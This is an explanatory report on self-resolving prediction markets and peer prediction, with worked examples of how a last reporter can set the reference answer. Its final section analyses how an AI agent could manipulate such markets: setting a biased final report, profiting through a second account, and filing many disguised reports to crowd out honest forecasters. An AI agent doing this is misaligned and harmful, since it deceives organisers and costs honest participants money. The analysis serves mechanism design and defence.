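# Last-mover power when an AI agent sets the answer that others are scored against

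## Why does it matter who reports last?

Last-mover power is the ability of the participant who reports last in a forecasting or evaluation system to set the answer that determines everyone else's reward. Such systems collect judgements from many people or AI agents and reward them with money, points or standing. Prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, are the best-known kind. Panels of reviewers, online product ratings and the human feedback that developers gather to train language models work in similar ways. Each system that rewards accuracy needs a reference answer, which is the report, price or verdict against which the organiser scores the other participants. In many systems the reference answer records a fact about the world that no participant controls. When no such fact is available, the organiser may take the reference answer from one of the participants, and the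 choice of participant then matters a good deal.

### Paying for forecasts when the truth comes out

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely an event is. One wet day does not show whether a forecaster who gave rain a 0.7 chance was right, so an organiser who wants to pay for good forecasts needs a formula that works across many of them. A scoring rule is such a formula, and it turns a stated probability and an outcome into a payment.

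A carelessly chosen scoring formula can reward bad forecasts. Suppose a rule pays a forecaster, in dollars, the probability she gave to the outcome that happened. She believes rain has a 0.7 chance. If she reports 0.7, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars. If she reports 1, she expects 0.70 dollars, so the rule rewards her for claiming a certainty she does not have.

A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to misreport. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out the standard definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A rule is proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The log score, which is strictly proper, is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she believes the probability of an event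 is 0.7, an honest report has an expected log score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611. Exaggerating to 0.9 lowers that to −0.765, and retreating to 0.5 lowers it to −0.693. The scores are negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, but an organiser can add a constant to every payment without changing anyone's incentives. The penalty for confident error is unlimited, and a forecaster who gives 0.01 to an event that then happens scores −4.6.

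Weather forecasters, economists and risk analysts have used scoring rules for decades. A plain scoring rule gets an honest forecast from each person but leaves the organiser with many different forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson addressed this with the market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes as a scoring rule that people share. Anyone may replace the current forecast, and whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. Forecasters therefore earn money if they improve the forecast and lose money if they worsen it. The scores of all the intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the organiser's total payment depends only on the starting forecast and the final one, however many people took part. The scheme is also equivalent to a betting market in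 which a computer program always offers to trade at the current price, so "report" and "price" are often interchangeable below.

In a small example with the log score, a market on some event stands at 0.5. Ana, who has studied the matter, moves it to 0.8. A last mover, the participant who reports after everyone else, then moves it down to 0.2, and the market closes. Later everybody can see whether the event happened.

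| | Move | Pay if the event happens | Pay if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 to 0.8 | ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 | ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 |
| Last mover | 0.8 to 0.2 | ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 | ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 |
| Sponsor's total bill | 0.5 to 0.2 | −0.916 | 0.470 |

The event happens, so at $100 a unit, Ana collects $47 and the last mover pays about $139. Ana's pay depends on her own report, the one before it and whether the event happens, but not on the last mover's report.

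This market is truth-settled, meaning it pays according to what people later observe to have happened. The last mover in such a market does have some power. Anyone who consulted the market at the close saw 0.2 when the better-informed number was 0.8, and decisions based on that figure may have gone wrong. But a last mover who privately agreed with Ana that the chance was 0.8 would expect to lose 0.832 by pushing the market to 0.2, so the push would make sense only if they had an outside interest, meaning something to gain from a particular answer apart from the market's payment. Someone who sincerely believed 0.2 would expect to gain 0.832 from the same push, which gives people an incentive to correct each other.

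### Questions that nobody can check

All of this depends on the event becoming observable in time to pay people, which doesn't happen for many important questions. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives three examples: the causal effect of a policy, the state of the economy or politics in the distant future, and whether a social media post is misinformation or violates the platform's terms.

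Causal effects are the least obvious of these. Suppose a government wants to know how many lives a mask mandate would save. Once it imposes the mandate, nobody will ever see the death toll without one. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why it would be misleading to compare two markets, one on deaths with a mandate and one on deaths without, where bets are cancelled in whichever case does not arise. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with the mandate. Both markets could therefore pay out correctly while giving the government the wrong idea of the mandate's effect.

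Peer prediction is the main family of methods for paying people in such cases. It rewards a report by its statistical relation to other people's reports instead of to the truth. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser named it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), with product reviews and similar ratings in mind. A buyer may know how often her dishwasher breaks down, but nobody else can verify it. There may also be no objective fact about whether a restaurant is good.

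The obvious scheme, paying two raters when they agree, can reward a false report, as Miller and colleagues show with a small example. A product is equally likely to be high or low quality. A high-quality product gives 85% of buyers a good experience, and a low-quality one gives 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience thinks worse of the product, but by Bayes' rule she still sees about a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If the system pays her for matching the next report, she should say "good", and the system loses her information.

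Their own method scores the prediction that a report implies. If the buyer reports "bad", the system calculates that the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good experience, and it applies the log score to that figure once the next report arrives. If she reports "good", the system calculates 71% and scores her on that. She believes the chance is 54%, so honestly reporting "bad" gives her an expected score of about −0.69, while falsely reporting "good" gives her about −0.75. She only has to report what happened to her and trust the system to do the calculations.

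Peer prediction gives a weaker guarantee than the one Ana had. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) notes that honesty is a dominant strategy under a truth-settled proper scoring rule, meaning it is the best choice whatever anyone else does. Under peer prediction, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning each rater does best by being honest if the others are honest too. Other equilibria exist, and some pay better. *Trick or Treat* (2014), by Gao, Mao and colleagues, describes an online experiment in which more than 3,000 participants privately received a signal and then reported it, truthfully or not, for money. Under one simple payment rule, universal honesty earned players an expected 0.91, while everyone giving the same answer regardless of their signals earned 1.20 or 1.50, depending on the answer. When coordinating paid more, most players coordinated on an uninformative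 answer. In a comparison group without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

### The beauty contest

Keynes described this problem in 1936 in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, where he compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average choice of all the competitors. A sensible competitor tries to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. She doesn't pick the faces that she or most people find prettiest, because the other competitors aren't picking that way either. Keynes argued similarly that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months.

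The same worry applies to any system that rewards agreement. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who privately thinks a paper is weak but expects her colleagues to mark nearly everything acceptable. If she is rewarded only for agreement, she may write "acceptable" too. Chen and colleagues also find that asking reviewers to rank papers instead of grading them, and rewarding agreement on each pair, favours honesty as long as each reviewer's honest view of which paper is better is more likely to match a colleague's view than to contradict it.

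There is also hopeful experimental evidence. Karger and colleagues divided forecasters into separate groups and rewarded each person for predicting the median forecast of another group, a method called reciprocal scoring. On questions with checkable answers, these forecasters were about as accurate as others paid by a proper scoring rule, and both did better than a control group with no reward for accuracy. The argument for the method is that if some forecasters are known to do the research properly, the best guess at what they will say is the truth as far as one can find it out. Karger and colleagues concede that the method is not "knave-proof", because a forecaster who has read a revealing article in a little-known language has a reason to ignore it if she doubts that anyone in the other group has seen it. Their answer is to make the groups large. If each of 50 people independently has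 a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9 to the power of 50).

In Keynes's beauty contest and in reciprocal scoring, the reference answer is an average or a median over many people, so one competitor can guess at it but can hardly move it. When the organiser takes the reference answer from a single participant, that participant can set it, and everyone else is trying to match their answer.

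### Three ways to be last

A participant can hold the last position by giving the final report in a sequence. Miller and colleagues noticed early that if a system scores each rater against the next one, the last rater has no incentive to lie or to tell the truth. If her report is uninformative as a result, the rater before her loses the incentive to be honest, and so does each earlier rater in turn. Miller and colleagues proposed closing the chain into a ring, in which the last three of ten raters report without seeing each other's answers and the system scores each of them against another of the three. Without this change, a small bribe or a mild preference is enough to decide the last rater's answer, because her pay is the same whatever she says, though she may well be honest out of habit if nothing sways her. Her answer then affects the pay of the rater before her. In a self-resolving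 market, which closes at a random moment and pays earlier forecasters by comparing their reports with the final one, whoever happens to report last holds this position.

A last mover can also move a price at the moment of settlement. Imagine a bet that pays $1 if a company's shares close above $50. A trader holds 100,000 of these bets, bought at 40 cents each, and a minute before the close the shares stand at $49.90. The trader buys enough shares to lift the price to $50.01 and loses $5,000 selling them the next day. The bets cost $40,000 and pay $100,000, so the trader makes $55,000 after the loss on the shares. The people on the other side of the bet lost to a real closing price, since the shares did trade at $50.01. Unlike an indifferent last rater, this trader has to pay to distort the outcome, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the cost of moving the price relative to the size of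 the bet.

The last position can also belong to whoever rules on the outcome. Even a truth-settled market needs someone to declare what happened. Suppose the last mover in Ana's market also has this job and falsely declares that the event did not occur. Ana's gain of 0.470 becomes a loss of 0.916, and the last mover's loss of 1.386 becomes a gain of 1.386. The scoring rule is still proper, but with respect to the declaration rather than the event. Miller and colleagues note that a member of an admissions committee who can in effect veto a candidate can always make her rating agree with the outcome by rating the candidate badly. Organisers of prediction markets have begun to use AI resolvers, AI systems that decide the official outcome on which a market pays.

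AI agents may come to hold the other two positions too. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes using peer prediction, which scores some models' answers by how they relate to other models' answers, to evaluate and train language models on tasks too hard for people to supply reliable answers. A person who rates last may not know who will profit from her answer, or may not care to work it out. A capable AI agent could calculate what every possible answer would earn for every participant, including itself, on thousands of questions at once. If such an agent gives the final report, moves the settling price or rules on the outcome, we need to know how far it can move the answer from the truth, what it would lose by doing so, and which rules would stop it.

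## How can a market settle on its own final report?

The simplest way to run a market on a question nobody can check is to pay traders according to the market's own closing price. The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed this in *Predictocracy* (2007), in which markets predict other markets and no observed result settles them. A 2008 review on Bayesian Investor Blog called the idea bizarre and its openness to manipulation "probably fatal".

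Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) explain in *Self-resolving information markets* that a well-informed trader in an ordinary market can count on the outcome to confirm her view, and the further the price is from the truth when she arrives, the more she stands to earn. If bets are instead settled on the closing price, she may have to bet on where misinformed traders will leave that price, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

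Srinivasan and colleagues designed their self-resolving market to restore the informed trader's reward. They observe that a forecaster who has read every earlier report and has some knowledge of her own knows more than anyone before her. If she is honest, her forecast can stand in for the truth. Most of the design is meant to stop earlier forecasters from profiting by misleading her.

### The rules

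For a yes/no question, the market works as follows.

1. The organiser publishes an opening probability. Forecasters then arrive one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports, adds whatever she privately knows, and reports once.
2. After every report, the organiser closes the market with a small fixed probability, α (alpha).
3. The final report, r, becomes the reference answer. The organiser uses it to score everyone except the last k forecasters.
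4. Each of the last k forecasters, including the one who supplied r, receives a flat fee, R.

A scored forecaster, t, receives

Σᵢ rᵢ × ln( qᵢ(t) / qᵢ(t−1) ),

where qᵢ(t) is the probability she gave to outcome i, qᵢ(t−1) is the probability that the forecaster before her gave to it, and the sum runs over the outcomes "yes" and "no". This is Hanson's market scoring rule with the final report in place of the observed outcome.

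Suppose Ana again moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, and the final forecaster honestly reports 0.9. Ana earns 0.9 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.331, or about $33 at $100 a unit. In the truth-settled market she earned 0.470 when the event happened. If the final report had been 0.2, she would have lost 0.639, whether or not the event happened.

Ana doesn't know r when she reports, but her payment changes at a constant rate as r changes, so only the average she expects for r matters to her. Her best report is always that average. Suppose she thinks final reports of 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely, so the average is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 then earns her an expected 0.193, while reporting 0.7 earns 0.167 and reporting 0.9 earns 0.148.

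The organiser wants Ana's belief about the event, so the scheme works only if the final report she expects equals that belief. The two are equal if the final forecaster sees Ana's honest report, believes it, and combines it correctly with further evidence. That forecaster will know everything Ana knows and more. Ana can't predict which way the extra evidence will move the forecast, so she expects the final report, on average, to equal her belief.

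Because the market closes at a random time, every forecaster has a reason to take care, including the one who turns out to be last. A forecaster who knew she was last would earn the same fee whatever she said. In this market, she knows only that at least k more people will follow her with probability (1 − α)^k, in which case the organiser will score her. An organiser who wants to score about T people can set α at 1/(T + k). With T = 100 and k = 21, each forecaster knows when she reports that she has an 84% chance of being scored. Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a version without flat fees, in which α is so low that each forecaster expects many more reports before the final one.

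Using one final report for everyone also limits how much the organiser pays. The scores of the intermediate reports cancel out, as they do in Hanson's scheme, so if the market opens at 0.5, the organiser pays the scored forecasters a combined total of at most ln 2, or 0.693, per unit. The organiser also pays the k flat fees.

Like Hanson's scheme, the market can run as an exchange that sells "yes" and "no" contracts. Each "yes" contract pays the final report in dollars, and each "no" contract pays $1 minus the final report, whereas in an ordinary market a winning contract pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing. At $100 a unit, Ana moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 by buying about 139 "yes" contracts for $91.63. If the final report is 0.9, each contract pays 90 cents, so she receives $124.77 and makes the same $33 profit.

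*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a similar market that uses play money. Participants share their evidence by chat as they trade, and a random draw then picks the winning side, with each side's probability of winning equal to its final price. For someone who cares only about average winnings, a contract that pays $1 with probability 0.9 is worth the same as one that always pays 90 cents. Srinivasan and colleagues pay the 90 cents directly because a draw would add luck to everyone's earnings.

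### Two temptations to misreport

Ana's reasoning assumed that she would be honest, but she might do better by misleading the final forecaster. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market opens at 0.5 and the first forecaster has a clue that moves her belief to either 0.49 or 0.99. The second forecaster, whose report determines her pay, has almost no information of his own. Suppose she sees the discouraging clue and believes 0.49. If she reports honestly, he also ends up very close to 0.49, and she earns practically nothing. If she falsely reports 0.99, he believes her and reports about 0.99, and she earns about 0.64. The log score rewards agreement on a confident forecast more than agreement on a hesitant one, so she gains by making both reports confident.

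The organiser could hide Ana's report from the reference forecaster, whose own report determines her pay, but then Ana has a reason to hedge. Suppose the opening probability is 0.5 and each of them holds an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Ana's clue points to "yes", so she believes the probability is 0.8. The reference forecaster will report 0.8 if his clue points to "yes" and 0.2 if it points to "no". Ana thinks there is a 68% chance that his clue points to "yes", so she expects him to report 0.61 on average. Her best report to the organiser is therefore 0.61 rather than the 0.8 she believes.

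Both temptations shrink as the reference forecaster gains independent evidence, which in the table means more of these 80% clues. The middle column shows Ana's best report when he can't see it. The right-hand column shows what the forecaster who believes 0.49 can expect to earn by reporting 0.99 instead, if the reference believes her.

| Independent clues the reference has | Ana's best hidden report (she believes 0.80) | Expected pay for a false 0.99 |
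|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.74 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.78 | −1.26 |

The lie stops benefiting the forecaster because she believes the answer is slightly more likely to be "no". If it is "no", most of the later clues will point to "no", and enough of them will outweigh her report. She would then have claimed 0.99 in a market that settled near zero.

### How large does k have to be?

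Srinivasan and colleagues turn this into a general limit. Call the difference between a forecaster's belief and the final report she expects her gap. If the final forecaster has k independent pieces of evidence that she lacks, her gap is at most

¼ × ( (1−η)/η − η/(1−η) ) × (1−δ)^k.

η (eta) is the lowest probability, under either answer, of any forecaster receiving any one of her possible clues. It limits how strong a single clue can be, because a clue is overwhelming evidence for "yes" only if it almost never appears when the answer is "no". δ (delta) measures how much the least informed forecaster knows. It is 0 if her clue is equally likely under both answers, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. It equals 1 minus the sum, over all her possible clues, of the square root of the product of each clue's probabilities under "yes" and "no". A clue that is right 80% of the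 time has η = 0.2 and δ = 1 − 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.2.

Suppose the organiser will tolerate a gap of 0.01 and the strongest clue anyone holds is right 80% of the time, so η is 0.2. The part of the formula before the last bracket then equals 0.9375, and k depends on the weakest clue.

| Weakest clue is right | δ | k needed for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.2000 | 21 |
| 72% of the time | 0.1020 | 43 |
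| 60% of the time | 0.0202 | 223 |

Srinivasan and colleagues likewise find that k is far more sensitive to δ than to η or to the organiser's tolerance. A stricter tolerance requires few extra forecasters, because each one shrinks the limit by the same proportion, but weak evidence requires many. For a question about the distant future, where most people know only slightly more than the published forecast, the last row is probably the realistic one, and an organiser would have to pay 223 flat fees to score anybody.

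The formula gives the worst case, and the actual gap can be much smaller. With ten of the 80% clues, Ana's hidden report differed from her belief by only 0.015, while the formula allows a gap of 0.10. But the clues have to be independent. If ten later forecasters have all read the same newspaper article, they supply only one clue between them.

### What the proof establishes

With a large enough k, honest reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This means that each forecaster's strategy is a best response to the others' at every point in the sequence, and that forecasters update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Each forecaster assumes that the earlier reports were honest and that the later ones will be, and given those beliefs she would lose money by misreporting. How large k must be depends on how much one forecaster's possible clues differ in strength, which the organiser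 may not know. An organiser who doesn't know this can still choose a k that keeps the expected gain from lying below any small amount, at least while the price is not very close to 0 or 1.

As in peer prediction, honesty is still only one equilibrium among others. In another, everyone reports 0.9 regardless of the evidence. The first forecaster would earn 0.368 for moving the market there from 0.5, and every scored forecaster after her would earn zero, because none improved on the previous report. Honest forecasters can expect to earn more than zero, so the group has no financial reason to prefer everyone reporting 0.9. This is an advantage over the payment rule that Gao and colleagues tested, under which players earned most by ignoring their signals.

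A group could still get stuck there. If one honest forecaster reports 0.6 while everyone else repeats 0.9, the market closes at 0.9 and she loses 0.226. To prevent this in reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues rely on forecasters who are known to do the research properly. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could agree on a lazy guess of zero or a researched estimate of 500 million. But if one of the three always does the research, nobody wins a prize by guessing zero.

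Srinivasan and colleagues describe two stranger equilibria. They consider the first, in which everyone swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no", too hard to coordinate to be a practical worry. The second can arise if the organiser, to pay people sooner, scores each forecaster against the one who reports a fixed, even number of places later. Forecasters could then alternate between 0 and 1, so that each reverses the report before hers but exactly matches the one she is scored against, and the formula would give each an infinite payment. Scoring everyone against the same final report rules this out.

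### What the proof assumes

The proof needs all of the following.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| Forecasters share a common prior: the same starting probabilities for the answer and for the clues people might hold | Ana can work out how later forecasters will interpret her report |
| Everyone is fully rational, cares only about average earnings, and knows that the others do too | People update by Bayes' rule and choose the report with the highest expected pay |
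| Different clues lead to different beliefs | Later forecasters can infer the evidence behind each report |
| Clues are independent once the answer is fixed | Each honest report adds fresh evidence |
| Every clue carries at least some minimum of information (δ is above 0) | A finite number of later reports is enough |
| No clue is overwhelming (η is above 0) | Later reports can outweigh any single false one |
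| Each person reports once | Nobody can mislead the others and then return to profit from it |
| Nobody has an outside interest | The final forecaster has no reason to prefer one answer |

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that most of these assumptions are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets, and that the only exception is the floor and ceiling on how informative clues can be. This is fair as a comparison of theorems, but an ordinary market copes better when an assumption fails. Suppose Ana and the other forecasters have different priors. She believes the probability is 0.8, but expects the others to settle on 0.6 even after seeing all the evidence, including hers. In a truth-settled market she should still report 0.8, because the event will decide her pay. In a self-resolving market she should report 0.6, so the organiser learns what Ana expects the others to conclude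 but not her own view of the evidence.

Independence is also doubtful in practice. Srinivasan and colleagues note that it may fail when evidence takes effort to gather, because how much people know then depends on their effort and expertise. They leave open both this problem and the question of how risk-averse people would behave. They also mention averaging several final reports, running a second market for reference, or placing trusted people at the end.

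The assumption about outside interests matters most for last-mover power. The final forecaster earns the flat fee whatever she reports, so only her uncertainty about being last gives her a financial reason to be honest. The theorem does not cover a forecaster who wants a particular answer and can tell that the market is about to close.

Yiling Chen, one of the three designers, has since worked on a market that does not depend on anyone's final belief. In *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026), traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the market closes once it has collected a set number of pieces, K. In the main example, traders forecast which of several language models is best at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, which each model gets right or wrong. The market then picks the winner at random, with better odds for models that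 answered more questions correctly. Each question the last contributor adds can change a model's share of correct answers by at most 1/K, or one percentage point when K is 100. Hossain and colleagues prove that traders can gain very little by holding evidence back. Their proof does not cover fabricated evidence. To catch that, they propose an AI judge whose decisions traders can dispute by putting down a stake.

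### What experiments have found

The largest test of a report-settled scheme is Karger and colleagues' experiment on reciprocal scoring. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to get closest to the real outcomes. A second group competed for the same prizes by trying to get closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 proven forecasters. A control group could win the prizes only by lottery.

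On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for people paid on outcomes, −0.52 for people paid on the panel's forecasts and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which also reflected how well people judged their own uncertainty, people paid on outcomes did somewhat better than those paid on the panel's forecasts, at −0.61 against −0.51. Those paid on the panel's forecasts lost little accuracy, even though they couldn't see the forecasts and might have been expected to hedge. However, they knew that the panel consisted of excellent forecasters, which helps in guessing what it will say. Participants in an open market have no such assurance about whoever reports last.

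In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save, and the organisers paid each person according to how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This shows that people can converge without an observable answer, though two teams with the same mistaken assumptions would also converge. Later research supported the low rankings for contact tracing and for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to the three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that their version of the order was stricter than most real ones. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted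 that they had sometimes misreported their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at 15%.

Tests of markets that settle on their own closing price have been smaller. In each of ten rounds, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams randomly split six people into two groups of three. Both groups estimated the share of black balls in an urn from the same random samples, but one group's bets settled on the true share and the other's on the closing price. The market closed at a random time that nobody knew in advance, so that nobody could guarantee a correct bet by placing a large one at the very end.

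The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, against 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Nearly all of that difference comes from a single round in which the ordinary market was badly wrong. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the sample is too small for statistical conclusions. They explain the similarity with the face value hypothesis, that traders take the question literally because its content is the only thing they can all expect each other to notice. One participant similarly told them there was nothing to go on but the samples. The instructions may have encouraged this literal reading by describing the closing price as the market's judgement of the probability.

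A larger experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, again found practically equal accuracy. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on this result because very few participants passed a check that they understood the rules. People who didn't realise that the closing price would settle their bets would trade as if the true answer would settle them. The review also describes a 2012 experiment by Slamka and colleagues, in which 78 people traded in an ordinary market or in one of three self-resolving designs. The self-resolving markets did slightly worse. But their forecasts on yes/no questions were no better than chance, so the traders may have had no knowledge for any market to collect.

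In another case, the organisers switched to self-resolution after trading had ended. Forsell and colleagues ran a market on which psychology findings would replicate, and it predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, and none of the participating psychologists objected. As the review notes, this doesn't show how people trade when they know the rule in advance.

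These market experiments all came before the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, so none included its buffer of k flat-fee forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues called empirical tests the most important next step, but no experiment on the complete mechanism appears to have been published. The existing experiments also leave out deliberate manipulation. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams warn that even if traders normally take the question at face value, the slightest sign of a manipulator might stop them from doing so.

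## What can a last mover with its own interests do?

The proof behind the self-resolving market assumes that everyone reports once and that nobody has an outside interest. An AI agent could easily break both assumptions, since one program can run many accounts and its owner may hold bets elsewhere or sell a product the question is about. Srinivasan and colleagues do not work through these cases. Unless another source is named, the figures below are this report's own calculations using their payment formula.

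### A free choice of answer

Suppose Ana has moved the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, and the agent that reports last agrees with her but wants a low answer. In a truth-settled market, pushing the price down to 0.2 would cost the agent an expected 0.832, or about $83 at $100 a unit. In the self-resolving market, the agent collects the same flat fee whatever it reports, so the push costs it nothing and Ana loses $64. Even a tiny outside interest can therefore decide the answer. The agent could also report 0, which would expose it to an unlimited loss in a truth-settled market.

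Everyone else whom the organiser scores against that report can also lose money. If these forecasters have together moved the price from 0.5 to 0.9, the organiser pays them $37 in total after an honest final report of 0.9, but they owe the organiser $139 if the final report is 0.1.

Paying the last agent a flat fee is better than scoring it in the same way as everyone else. If it were scored, the organiser would be comparing its report with itself, and the formula would reward it for moving as far as possible from the previous report. An agent that knew it was last would therefore do best by contradicting everyone before it. With the price at 0.8, repeating 0.8 would earn nothing, reporting 1 would earn 0.223 and reporting 0 would earn 1.609.

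The market's main protection is its random close. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) considers using self-resolving markets inside a larger system for group decisions. It calls the last trader "extremely powerful", but notes that by the time this trader knows it is last, it is too late to exploit the position.

With α at 1/121 and k at 21, any single report has a 0.8% chance of being last and an 84% chance of being scored. An agent that believes 0.8 and reports 0.2 loses an expected 0.70 units, assuming that later forecasters move the forecast back to 0.8. Because the agent has only a 1 in 121 chance of setting the answer, the lie is worthwhile only if setting the answer is worth more than about 85 units, or $8,500. This protection would deter someone with a small side bet, but probably not a company waiting for a verdict on the safety of its main product.

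### Profiting through a second account

The agent's outside interest can also be a position in the same market. Suppose the agent controls two accounts, and the market runs as an exchange at $100 a unit.

1. The first account raises the price from 0.5 to 0.8, as Ana did earlier, by buying 138.6 "yes" contracts for about $91.60.
2. The second account happens to report last, and reports 0.99.
3. Each contract pays 99 cents, so the first account receives $137.20 and makes a profit of about $45.60. The second account also collects the flat fee.

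The agent can do this without knowing anything about the question. Trades between the two reports don't reduce its profit, because the first account's pay depends only on the price it found, the price it left and the final report.

Well-informed traders can make the scheme more profitable. Suppose they have correctly moved the price from 0.5 to 0.1 before the first account arrives. That account can then buy from 0.1 up to 0.99, and a final report of 0.99 earns it $222. The traders who were right lose $159, and the organiser pays the remaining $64. Whoever can overrule the truth can therefore profit from an accurate price, whereas informed traders in a truth-settled market profit by correcting an inaccurate one.

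*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a related problem, in which traders can affect the event they bet on. In one equilibrium, the first trader sets a price that lets two traders share the profit from a coordinated outcome. The two traders need some reason to expect each other's cooperation unless the same agent runs both accounts.

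### How often can one agent be last?

If N traders report once each in random order and M of them are manipulators, the chance that a manipulator reports last is M/N. With 5 manipulators among 100 traders, it is 5%. The organiser can reduce this risk by attracting more honest traders.

Brown and McCormick warn that manipulation could become much easier if one agent can report many times, because an organiser who can't identify participants can exempt only the last k trades from scoring, not the last k traders.

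Suppose an agent files m reports after each honest one. The market closes on the first honest report with probability α, on the second with probability α(1−α)^(m+1), and so on. An honest report is therefore last with probability α / (1 − (1−α)^(m+1)), and the agent is last otherwise.

| Agent's reports per honest report (m) | Chance the agent is last, α = 0.05 | Chance the agent is last, α = 1/121 |
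|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 75% |
| 9 | 88% | 90% |
| 99 | 95% | 99% |

The agent's chance of being last is close to its share of all reports. A low α, which gives the market time to collect more forecasts, slightly improves the agent's odds.

This greatly changes what the two-account scheme earns. Suppose that the market would settle at 0.5 on average without the agent's final report, and that the first account buys the amount that suits its chance of success. The scheme's expected earnings are then 12 cents with a 5% chance of being last and about $44 with an 88% chance.

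The extra reports are free, because a report that repeats the current price changes nothing and scores zero. If it falls among the last k reports, it earns the flat fee. The chance of this is 16% when α is 1/121 and k is 21. The organiser would therefore be paying the agent to crowd out honest forecasters. A person who wanted to file nine reports for every honest one would have to recruit accomplices or keep inventing identities. Wherever opening an account is cheap, a program could file that many on thousands of questions at once, varying the timing and size of its reports so that they seem to come from many forecasters.

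An agent that files a large share of the market's reports also weakens the buffer of k forecasters. If it files nine reports out of ten, a buffer of 21 contains only about two honest ones. That is too few to stop forecasters with no outside interest from gaining by misleading the final forecaster.

Suppose honest forecasters resist, and each one moves the price back to 0.8 after the agent has pushed it to 0.2. If the market closes at 0.2, the forecasters lose 0.832 on each scored correction, and the agent gains the same amount on each scored reversal. If it closes at 0.8, the gains and losses swap. With nine reports to one and α at 0.05, the agent expects to gain at least 0.62 from each correction it reverses. Honest forecasters who keep moving the price back to the right answer should then expect to lose.

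### Shading forecasts in anticipation

The possibility of manipulation can distort forecasts even if nobody manipulates, because each forecaster scores best by reporting what she expects the final report to be. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a manipulator will report last and say 0.1, and otherwise expects an honest final report averaging 0.7. Her best report is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52, and the organiser can't tell from it that she thinks the event is fairly likely.

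Her reward for being informed almost disappears as well. If she trusted the market, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7 would earn her an expected $8.20. Given her suspicion, her best report is 0.52, which earns an expected 8 cents, and an honest report of 0.7 would have an expected loss of $7. She has no financial reason to spend an hour researching the question.

Other people could recover her belief if they knew exactly what she feared. Subtracting 0.03 from her forecast of 0.52 and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.7. But they usually won't know, and a suspicious forecaster who believes 0.7 gives the same forecast as a trusting one who believes 0.52.

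The figure of 0.52 also assumes that if no manipulator is last, the final forecaster will be honest. But she won't know she is last, so she has the same reason to shade her report. If forecasters expect her to say 0.52, the best report falls to 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.03 = 0.394. If they expect her to say 0.394, it falls to 0.306. Repeating the calculation moves the best report toward 0.1, the manipulator's own number, even though the chance of a manipulator is still only 30%.

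People may follow this argument for only a step or two, and it fails if the final forecaster is honest out of habit. In the urn experiment, people seem to have simply answered the question as asked, without reasoning this way at all. Software agents built to maximise their pay might follow the argument much further.

Differing priors have a similar effect without any manipulator. Suppose 60% of traders would settle on 0.9 and 40% on 0.3, and each group dismisses the other's reports. Everyone's best report is then 0.66, which neither group believes. Brown and McCormick speculate that such a market might work like token voting, where votes count in proportion to the tokens held. In this example the number of reports on each side decides the answer, which again favours an agent with many accounts.

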